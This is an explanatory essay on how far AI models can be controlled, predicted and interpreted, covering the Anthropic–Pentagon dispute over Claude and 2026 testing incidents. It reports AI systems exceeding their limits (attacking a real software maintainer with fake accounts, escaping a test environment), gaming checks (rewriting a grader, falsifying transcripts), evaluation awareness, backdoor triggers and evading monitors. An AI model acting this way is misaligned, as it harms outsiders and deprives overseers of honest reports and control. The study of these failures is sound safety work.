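The bank example is easy to analyse because it is linear, which means that doubling an input doubles its effect and the effects of two inputs add up. Language models are nonlinear. Telling an agent twice to be brief doesn't shorten its replies twice as much, and an instruction to be brief doesn't cancel an instruction to be thorough. Engineers often treat a nonlinear system as roughly linear for small changes around a particular state. But *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) notes that linearity is only an approximation for language models, and that the resulting guarantees hold only near that state. Small adjustments might work reliably on ordinary complaints about fees, but the bank still wouldn't know what they do when a customer pastes in a forty-page contract.

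Researchers don't agree on what a model's state is, either. For Cheng and colleagues it is the text of the conversation, while Amo Alonso and Pavone use a different state on each axis. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) studies Mamba, a type of model whose explicit hidden state suits the mathematics better, and distinguishes control of that state from control of the output. The bank cares about the output, since customers don't see the hidden state. Cheng and colleagues can test outputs without settling what happens inside the model, but their method can't explain why a model failed. The state is even harder to define for an agent that sends emails and edits files, because part of it is then in other people's inboxes.

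The target behaviour is also hard to specify. A thermometer can measure a room's temperature and a program can score formality, but no instrument measures whether mortgage advice is fair and accurate. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) presents a method meant to find the internal states from which a harmful reply will follow whatever the controller does, much as the bank could no longer correct a drift above 0.1. The method identifies harmful replies with a classifier, a program trained on examples that people have labelled, so its guarantees can be no better than the classifier.

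Training a model against an imperfect measure can also teach it to exploit the measure's flaws. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe an experiment in which a model learning to code could rewrite the program that graded its work. It tried this from the start and failed, so it went back to solving the problems. Once cheating earned more reward than further improvement, it returned to cheating. A thermostat doesn't have this problem, because the room it heats can't tamper with the thermometer. Control theory has methods for handling opponents, and Perrier recommends them for studying deception by AI systems, but they work best when the opponent's goals are known, and nobody can yet determine a model's goals from its weights.

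## A test case: who controlled Claude inside the Pentagon

In 2026 two American courts had to consider how much control Anthropic kept over Claude when the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) was running it. The dispute is a good test because the owner and the operator were different organisations, and each had a strong interest in telling the judges what the other could do to Claude.

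### Two limits on use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones and permitted even offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

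Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the department two kinds of reason for the limits. Some concerned law and values, such as AI enabling kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Others concerned Claude's behaviour. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei wrote that the limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic was judging its own product, but Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called the concerns "understandable" when the two sides met in February. He complained that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

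The two sides were partly arguing about different kinds of control. The department wanted a legal right, which Anthropic could have granted by signing. But signing would not have changed Claude's weights, so Claude would have been just as unreliable at choosing targets as before.

Anthropic refused to sign. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it on 25 September.

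### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, justified the designation in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic denied that it could, telling the D.C. Circuit in April that it had no "kill switch" and no access to Claude once the department had deployed it, as Miller and Swift reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (2026).

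The government did not rebut Anthropic's account of how deployment works, and Judge Lin accepted it:

- Anthropic's part ends when it hands the model to the department or one of its main contractors. After that, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model.
- A deployed model is static, so it does not change by itself.
- Anthropic cannot update Claude as a company updates ordinary software. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.
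- The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests.
- Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the department's staff write.

Much of this comes from Anthropic's head of public sector business, who is not a neutral witness. But the government had a strong incentive to contradict him and produced no evidence that he was wrong. It also relied on his description of the testing in its own argument.

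The usage policy was therefore only a contract. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene, whereas Claude Gov just records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. An officer who let Claude choose and attack targets would have broken the agreement, but Anthropic could not have stopped him and might never have found out.

Anthropic could learn about the department's use of Claude only from other people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and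 Michael did not identify anything the company had done to interfere with it.

Anthropic had more influence over Claude before delivering it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov. The model refused some of the staff's requests, and the agency needed Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem. The way a company builds its model can block even uses that everybody wants to allow, whereas a contract can fail to prevent the uses it forbids.

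### Drift, hidden biases and the black box

Michael also wrote that Claude might "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The department would then, he wrote, be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

A deployed model's weights are static, so Anthropic cannot introduce anything into it, which rules out the kind of drift Michael described. The model may still become less useful as the world changes, but that gives Anthropic no way to interfere with it.

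Hidden behaviour is a harder problem. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until a prompt contained a certain phrase. Freezing the model would preserve this fault, and the department's tests might easily miss it unless a test prompt included the phrase. The government's lawyers eventually relied on a fear of this kind, that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a model before delivery to suit its own moral and policy judgements.

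Judge Lin answered that the government had offered no evidence that the department's tests were inadequate. The government also didn't claim that an audit of the Claude models already in use had found tampering. The ruling is fair on the evidence, since the department had to justify its decision and did not. But the ruling doesn't show that the tests would catch a hidden fault.

The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. In Judge Lin's view, Anthropic then differed only in that the department said it no longer trusted the company. She thought this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism of the government's views.

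Opacity and trust are not so easy to separate, because a buyer who can't inspect a model thoroughly has to rely partly on its maker's word. The same opacity can therefore matter more with one supplier than with another. Even so, the department had weak grounds for singling out Anthropic. The company stated its limits openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company planning sabotage would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

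### The next version of Claude

At the D.C. Circuit's hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that even without a kill switch, the department would still have a concern, because "The model is unpredictable". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he and Judge Neomi Rao also raised Claude's opacity. Katsas was right that the concern would remain. Fixed weights guarantee that the department will have the same model tomorrow, but they don't guarantee that anybody knows how it will respond to an untested message.

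The government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust, and that Anthropic might well draw new red lines. Anthropic's lawyer replied that if the department didn't trust the model, it could stop doing business with the company.

A judge's remark at a hearing is not a ruling, and none of the holdings reported in the fullest accounts of the decision is based on opacity as such. Those accounts are Bot Mutiny's and *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, relied on Anthropic's power to shape Claude and to refuse some uses of it.

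Under the 2018 statute, a supply chain risk exists if anybody could "manipulate" a product's design or use and so "deny" the department its function. CCIA explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither meaning requires a bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so it did not need to decide whether the company was trustworthy. It also left the secretary to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

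On the kill switch, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). This reasoning resembles the European rule that a manufacturer keeps control of a product as long as it can supply updates.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the neighbouring words in the statute, which include "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable, however honest it is about them. At the hearing, she had said that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation a "spectacular overreach".

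Judge Lin had also considered future versions. She pointed out that the department decides when to deploy a new model, so any danger from one was not urgent. Both points are correct but incomplete. The department can refuse the next Claude, but then it must keep using the old one, and Katsas remarked at the hearing that AI three months later would be totally different. How much power this gives Anthropic depends on how quickly an old model becomes useless and how easily the department can buy a good one elsewhere. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. If that was true, Anthropic had modest influence over the military's future AI.

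The majority described a developer's influence accurately, but the description fits every developer. Any company that trains a successor to its model shapes what the successor will do, with more or less skill. Anthropic differed from other developers by refusing, in a contract, to permit two uses. It had no technical means of enforcing that contract, although it could have trained a later model to refuse those uses too.

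The two courts contradict each other less than their results suggest, because they applied different definitions. The statute Judge Lin applied concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that narrower definition. The statute before the D.C. Circuit, at least as the majority read it, can cover a company that openly shapes its model and restricts its use, even if Judge Lin's does not.

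### Rulings about speech and procedure

Much of the litigation has little bearing on who controlled Claude. Judge Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and the Fifth Amendment by acting before the company had notice and a chance to respond. In a separate case, the D.C. Circuit disagreed on both issues. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on AI regulation, and that the need for speed justified hearing from the company afterwards.

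A government can lawfully stop buying from a company but can break the law by punishing it, regardless of how much control the company has over its product. Judge Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing could change what counts as a supply chain risk, but not what Anthropic can do to a model on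 the department's systems.

### The owner and the operator compared

| | Anthropic, the owner | The department, the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rights | Owned Claude and set the terms of use, including the two limits | Could use Claude within those terms, or choose another supplier |
| Running the system | Could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, but could decline to supply the next one | Decided when to deploy a model and when to remove it |
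| Predicting | Knew how it had trained Claude and how Claude tended to fail, but could not see the department's prompts | Knew what it used Claude for, and tested each model before approving it |
| Interpreting | Could study the model's workings, with partial success | Had a "black box" |
| Correcting | Could train a replacement | Could restrict or withdraw the model, or ask Anthropic for changes |

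The department could stop Claude but could not explain it. Anthropic could shape Claude beforehand but could not reach it afterwards.

Even stopping Claude was harder than the table suggests. The department gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company would continue its services for up to six months. The military could presumably have disconnected Claude in an afternoon, but it was evidently reluctant to do without Claude during active operations, even though it had just called Anthropic a threat to national security.

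Anthropic could not enforce its contract through software, but the contract still mattered to anyone who meant to keep it. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. In combat this would be a serious constraint. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to want the limit on autonomous weapons removed from Claude's contract, because a commander who used Claude against Anthropic's advice would be less unsure of the supplier but more unsure of how the weapon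 would behave.

Explaining a mistake would have required both organisations. If Claude had misread an intelligence report, for example, the department would have had the prompt and the reply, while Anthropic would have had the people most likely to work out what had gone wrong inside the model. Those people couldn't have begun until the department showed them the prompt, which might well have been secret, and even then they might have failed.

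The same division makes it hard to satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires one person to understand both a system's capabilities and the possible effects of its use. Anthropic's engineers knew how Claude tended to fail but could not watch the military use it. Officers knew what they were using it for but had much less experience of its failures. Amodei's emails and the department's feedback to Anthropic on its models were two ways of combining this knowledge. The department will need a similar exchange with whichever company replaces Anthropic, since that company's model will be a black box too.

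## How far AI behaviour can be predicted and interpreted

The Pentagon tested each version of Claude before approving it, and Judge Katsas still called the model unpredictable. The testing and the remark were both reasonable, because a test predicts some things about a model much better than others. A bank that is about to launch a mortgage agent, for example, might want to predict:

- its *average performance*, such as the share of questions it answers correctly
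- the *rate of a known failure*, such as how often it quotes an out-of-date interest rate
- *rare or new failures*, which happen once in 100,000 conversations or which nobody has thought of looking for

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the bank's staff send the agent 1,000 randomly chosen real customer questions and check every answer. If 920 are correct, the agent's accuracy is about 92%, with a margin of error of less than two percentage points. If 20 of the answers quote an old interest rate, the agent makes that mistake about 2% of the time, and probably between 1% and 3%. This estimate is rougher, but the bank can use it to plan for between 10,000 and 30,000 such mistakes over a million conversations.

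Now suppose that none of the 1,000 answers tells a customer to ignore a court summons. If the agent does this with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no case in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^1,000, which is about 5% when p is 0.003. So the bank can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses, and this test can't show whether the true rate is far lower or zero. At the same confidence level, n trials without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n, so the bank would need about three million such trials to rule out a rate above one in a million, and somebody would have to check every answer.

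The trials also have to be independent. If the bank writes 100 questions and asks each of them ten times, it gets 1,000 answers but has tried only 100 situations. If failures depend mostly on the situation, a test with no failures shows only that the agent fails in fewer than about 3% of situations.

Developers can search for rare failures on a scale that no bank could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that this scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. At the rate found in the first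 scan, a test of 1,000 trials would have found no incidents 98% of the time.

A search like this finds failures only after they have happened. Developers have to rely on argument for failures that nobody has seen yet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The report lists limits to this judgement, including that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

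### When the test is not like the use

All these estimates assume that test conditions resemble those in actual use. The bank's old questions came from customers who expected a human to read them, and people may write differently to a machine or try to trick it. A larger sample of the old questions wouldn't help with either problem.

Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies, and none scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use. They suspect that no responsibly conducted study of the most dangerous behaviours ever will, because a fully realistic test of whether a model would attack someone would have to expose a real person to attack.

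The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is known as *evaluation awareness*. Suppose the mortgage agent gives harmful advice in 2% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. The bank will then measure a failure rate of 0.2%. Running ten times as many tests will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 2%.

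The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in one set of tests that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage AI safety research. AISI called this its most encouraging finding, but could not rule out that the models had behaved well because they recognised the test.

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier* summarises research from 2026 in which replaying real conversations and simulating real deployments gave more accurate measurements of misbehaviour. But it also reports that when researchers trained models on texts describing how tests and monitors work, the models scored as safer on benchmarks and evaded the monitors. Such texts will be hard to keep out of training data, because AI researchers publish their methods and developers train models on published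 text.

### The July incident, replayed

In July 2026 AISI set several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It gave them access to the real internet and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for its own model, Claude Mythos 5, at nine of 43 runs. In the worst of these, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

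During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It might therefore have believed they were fictional, and might have stopped if it had known they were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident.

An agent can't keep the whole record of a long task in view, so from time to time it writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and that the internet was real. They let the model continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a program with no internet access simulated the responses to its actions. Separately, they gave the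 model each edited summary and asked whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

The added information changed the model's answers. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But its conduct stayed the same. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every replay. The researchers then added a section telling it outright not to attack, and it still did so in 3 replays out of 25. (So the prohibition did work in 22 of the 25, which is more than the facts alone achieved.)

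Six of the seven models compared, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. The measured gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

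Asking a model what it would do is an easy way to predict its behaviour, but the answer may not match what it does. A bank could describe a situation to its agent and ask whether it would be right to recommend a certain loan. The agent might correctly answer no, then recommend the loan an hour later in the middle of a long task. Uuk and colleagues advised regulators to prioritise tests of what models do over tests that rely on what models report about themselves.

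Järviniemi and colleagues call this behaviour a form of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5, for example, often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid arguments the team found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which let the model continue its task. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but say their evidence for this is indirect.

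The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. In each, the model had to complete a hacking exercise, and they recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason it gave in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
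| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score but can't be expected to behave the same way. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that the attack wouldn't work, which suggests that it might try the attack if the setting were easier or if it were more skilled. Indeed, OpenAI's next two models in the table are more capable and have higher rates.

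Opus 5.5's score may partly reflect the model recognising that it was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often, and also behaved much better. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. Until somebody can separate the two explanations, a bank would be unwise to treat Opus 5.5's 0% as a forecast of how it will behave in use.

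Suspicion that a test is not real can also inflate the rate of misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought that nobody could be hurt, its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real targets. But the attacks broke the rules of the exercise even if the targets were fictional, and Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers take misbehaviour seriously even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. That seems right, since some models also write this in real use.

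### Who saw it coming

The programmer Simon Willison found the incident "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given the models internet access and disabled the safeguards. Anthropic attributed it partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the company had described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models.

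People had foreseen this kind of failure, but apparently nobody had foreseen this instance or estimated its rate. There was no test of the right kind, though a small one would probably have been enough to find it. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, so ten runs under the same conditions would have had about a 90% chance of showing the problem at least once. Later scenarios also reproduced the behaviour without an internet connection. The earlier documents might be enough for a court asking whether this kind of harm was foreseeable, but they would have been less useful to an engineer deciding whether to connect the model to the internet.

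People don't always realise how badly they are predicting. In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), 119 students in Zurich played 30 practice rounds of a video game about landing a spaceship between two flags. They then watched the first 50 to 75% of each recorded landing, some by a human and some by a small neural network, and earned money for correctly guessing whether it would succeed. The researchers matched the human and the network for skill, so a difference in success rates doesn't explain why the network was harder to predict.

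Students who knew whether a human or the network was flying correctly predicted 69.8% of the human's successful landings and 61.6% of the network's. For failures, the figures were 65.9% and 54.2%, where chance would have given 50%. The results were similar for students who weren't told, so the network was probably harder to predict because of how it flew, not because students were prejudiced against machines. Human players usually steadied the ship above the landing pad and came down, while the network tended to drift outside the flags and then slide along the ground between them. The students thought they had predicted both equally well.

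That network was tiny by current standards, and a language model's writing is far more humanlike than the network's flying was. This likeness may make a language model easier to predict, or it may only make people more confident that they can predict it. The experiment is still a good reason to measure people's predictions rather than ask them how well they understand a system. For example, a manager who says she knows what the bank's agent will do could write down her guesses before seeing its replies.

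### Reading what a model writes

If a bank knew why its agent gives bad advice, it might foresee failures that no test had covered. The most accessible evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning that current models usually write out before they answer. AISI's investigators relied on it heavily and say they couldn't have understood the incident without it.

Monitoring written reasoning would also have helped OpenAI. In the same month, AI agents running a cybersecurity test there escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system wasn't running at the time. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that one agent wrote that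 attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, but that the task was impossible, others were doing it, and it should continue.

Mythos 5's reasoning was less revealing. In AISI's replays, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11–57% of the runs in which a model continued the attack, depending on the model. Reasoning that excuses an action can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's invalid reasoning made it look acceptable. OpenAI's estimate of what its monitor would have caught therefore depends on agents producing reasoning that reveals what they are doing.

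Agents can also tamper with the record. Henry reports that METR, an independent organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, found that the agents had researched how to falsify or delete their transcripts because they believed a program would score them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications. These were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

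A model sometimes doesn't mention what influenced its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions that mentioned a reward for even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. This behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, but the reward clearly had an effect, because without those instructions the model always gave an odd number.

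Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A bank can still learn a lot by reading its agent's reasoning, if the supplier lets it, but shouldn't treat a lack of warning signs there as evidence that nothing is wrong.

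### Tracing features inside the model

Other methods examine the model's activations. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations down into *features*, which are patterns that tend to appear with something a person can name. They can then estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output and draw the result as a graph.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to check an odd reply from Opus 4.6. A user had given the model a sum and told it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. The reply alone couldn't rule out a cover-up, but the graph suggested that the model had relied more on an answer it had worked out before using the tool. A feature for numbers ending in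 91 was already active while the model was reading the question. A feature for numbers ending in 92 became active when the tool returned its result, but it had less influence on the final answer.

This explains only one reply to one sum, but it would interest a bank, whose agent should report the mortgage calculator's figure and not its own estimate. It suggests that the model will ignore a tool whenever its own answer is strong enough, though someone would still have to test how often that happens with mortgages.

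Features also cover only what the second network has learned to pick out. In an auditing exercise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a model with a hidden fault and various tools for finding it. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, whichever of the other tools they were combined with. They revealed features for single symptoms, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but no feature for what the symptoms had in common. Newer techniques may do better. *AI safety at the frontier* describes one from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, which picks out a small set of concepts that a model can put into words and uses in multi-step reasoning.

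### Translating activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool for translating activations into English is easier to use because anyone can read its output. Activations reconstructed from the translations capture roughly 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

Researchers have translated a model's activations into text to look for evaluation awareness that the model doesn't express. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was going to replace it and that he was having an affair, which gave it the chance to blackmail him. In one run it declined, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the translation of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

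The researchers translated activations from 50 random points in each response across 16 evaluations, and counted a response as aware of being tested if any of the translations referred to a test. On ten of the evaluations, they counted more than 5% of responses as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in its responses. The blackmail test was the only evaluation where it did so in more than 5% of responses.

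The researchers chose the 5% threshold because the tool had flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, or 4%, from ordinary coding work, but with a sample that small, the true background rate could be as high as about 14%. They have better evidence that the tool measures something real. When they rewrote test questions to look more like everyday requests, for instance, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried. They warn, however, that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test. On the blackmail test, the tool detected awareness less often than the model expressed it openly, because checking 50 points in a very long response can easily miss the relevant passage.

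The translations also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the tool may name a source that the text doesn't mention. Its claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than details, and when they recur at several points in the text. Readers can check the tool's claims about the text against the text itself, but not its claims about the model's reasoning, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the latter mainly as hypotheses and test them by other methods.

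One of those hypotheses led to the cause of a fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. Engineers who know this can clean the data. Otherwise, they could only have penalised Russian answers and hoped that this would fix the fault.

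### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that a full account of how models work has proved difficult, to explain why Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. Work on tools that translate activations into text is going better, and Anthropic now checks models in use with monitors based on these tools. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

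The company made this change partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative, so it needs to examine activations directly, and because its investigators keep having to explain incidents like AISI's. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In a passage Henry quotes, the team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", those of large models working as agents and reasoning at length. The July incidents involved this kind of behaviour. Henry found no sign in the reports on the Hugging Face break-in that anyone had examined the model's activations, and METR couldn't send the model a question afterwards.

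Developers are fairly open about how little they understand. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, wrote in September that "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard", according to VandeHei and Allen. That week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of increasingly capable AI that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Altman was writing about AI's effects on the world, which people could fail to foresee even if they understood every weight in a model, much as the inventors of the car engine did not foresee suburbs. Hubinger's statement is more relevant to a bank, because his job is to find faults before release and he reports that this is getting harder.

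### Has interpretation improved prediction?

Interpretation has clearly improved some explanations of models' behaviour, but the best evidence is mixed on whether it has helped anyone predict that behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their translations could be used to predict a model's behaviour. The translations improved during training, though sometimes only slightly, as on one test where the score rose from 83% to 86%. But the researchers point out that a language model that only read the original text would probably have scored well too. The tests show that the translations contain useful information, but not that they are better than the text for predicting behaviour.

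In their auditing exercise, the faulty model had learned of 52 invented preferences of the program that scored its answers, and had been trained to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. AI investigators with the translation tool could find this root cause even without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Yet they did not find significantly more of the individual bad habits than investigators without the tool. This makes sense, because someone can know that a model exploits the flaws in a scoring program without knowing what those flaws are, and so without being able to predict what the model will do.

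The clearest successes are predictions about what will happen if someone changes the model's activations. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, the translation indicated that it was going to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the translation to refer to a mouse, converted it back into activations and fed these to the model, which then switched to "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time. In the test with odd and even numbers, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the same way, and the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same sort. These predictions are about the effects of editing activations, which a bank would not do while serving customers.

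The Russian answers come closer to what a bank would want, because the model's activations indicated Russian before the text switched to it, so a monitor might have stopped the reply in time. But the model switched language in all five transcripts the researchers examined, so those transcripts can't show how often the same sign would appear before a normal answer. To measure that, someone would have to record the warnings first and then count how many were followed by failures.

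For now, interpretation may help prediction most by showing when a test result is untrustworthy. If the translations suggest that a model recognised the test, the bank knows that a clean result is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than the 3/n bound implies.

### Predicting without understanding

People can often predict something without being able to explain it, as Kandul and colleagues remark. For example, doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still disagree about how it works. Doctors know from trials roughly how many patients it helps and what harm it can do. Because an effective dose is close to a toxic one, they also test their patients' blood.

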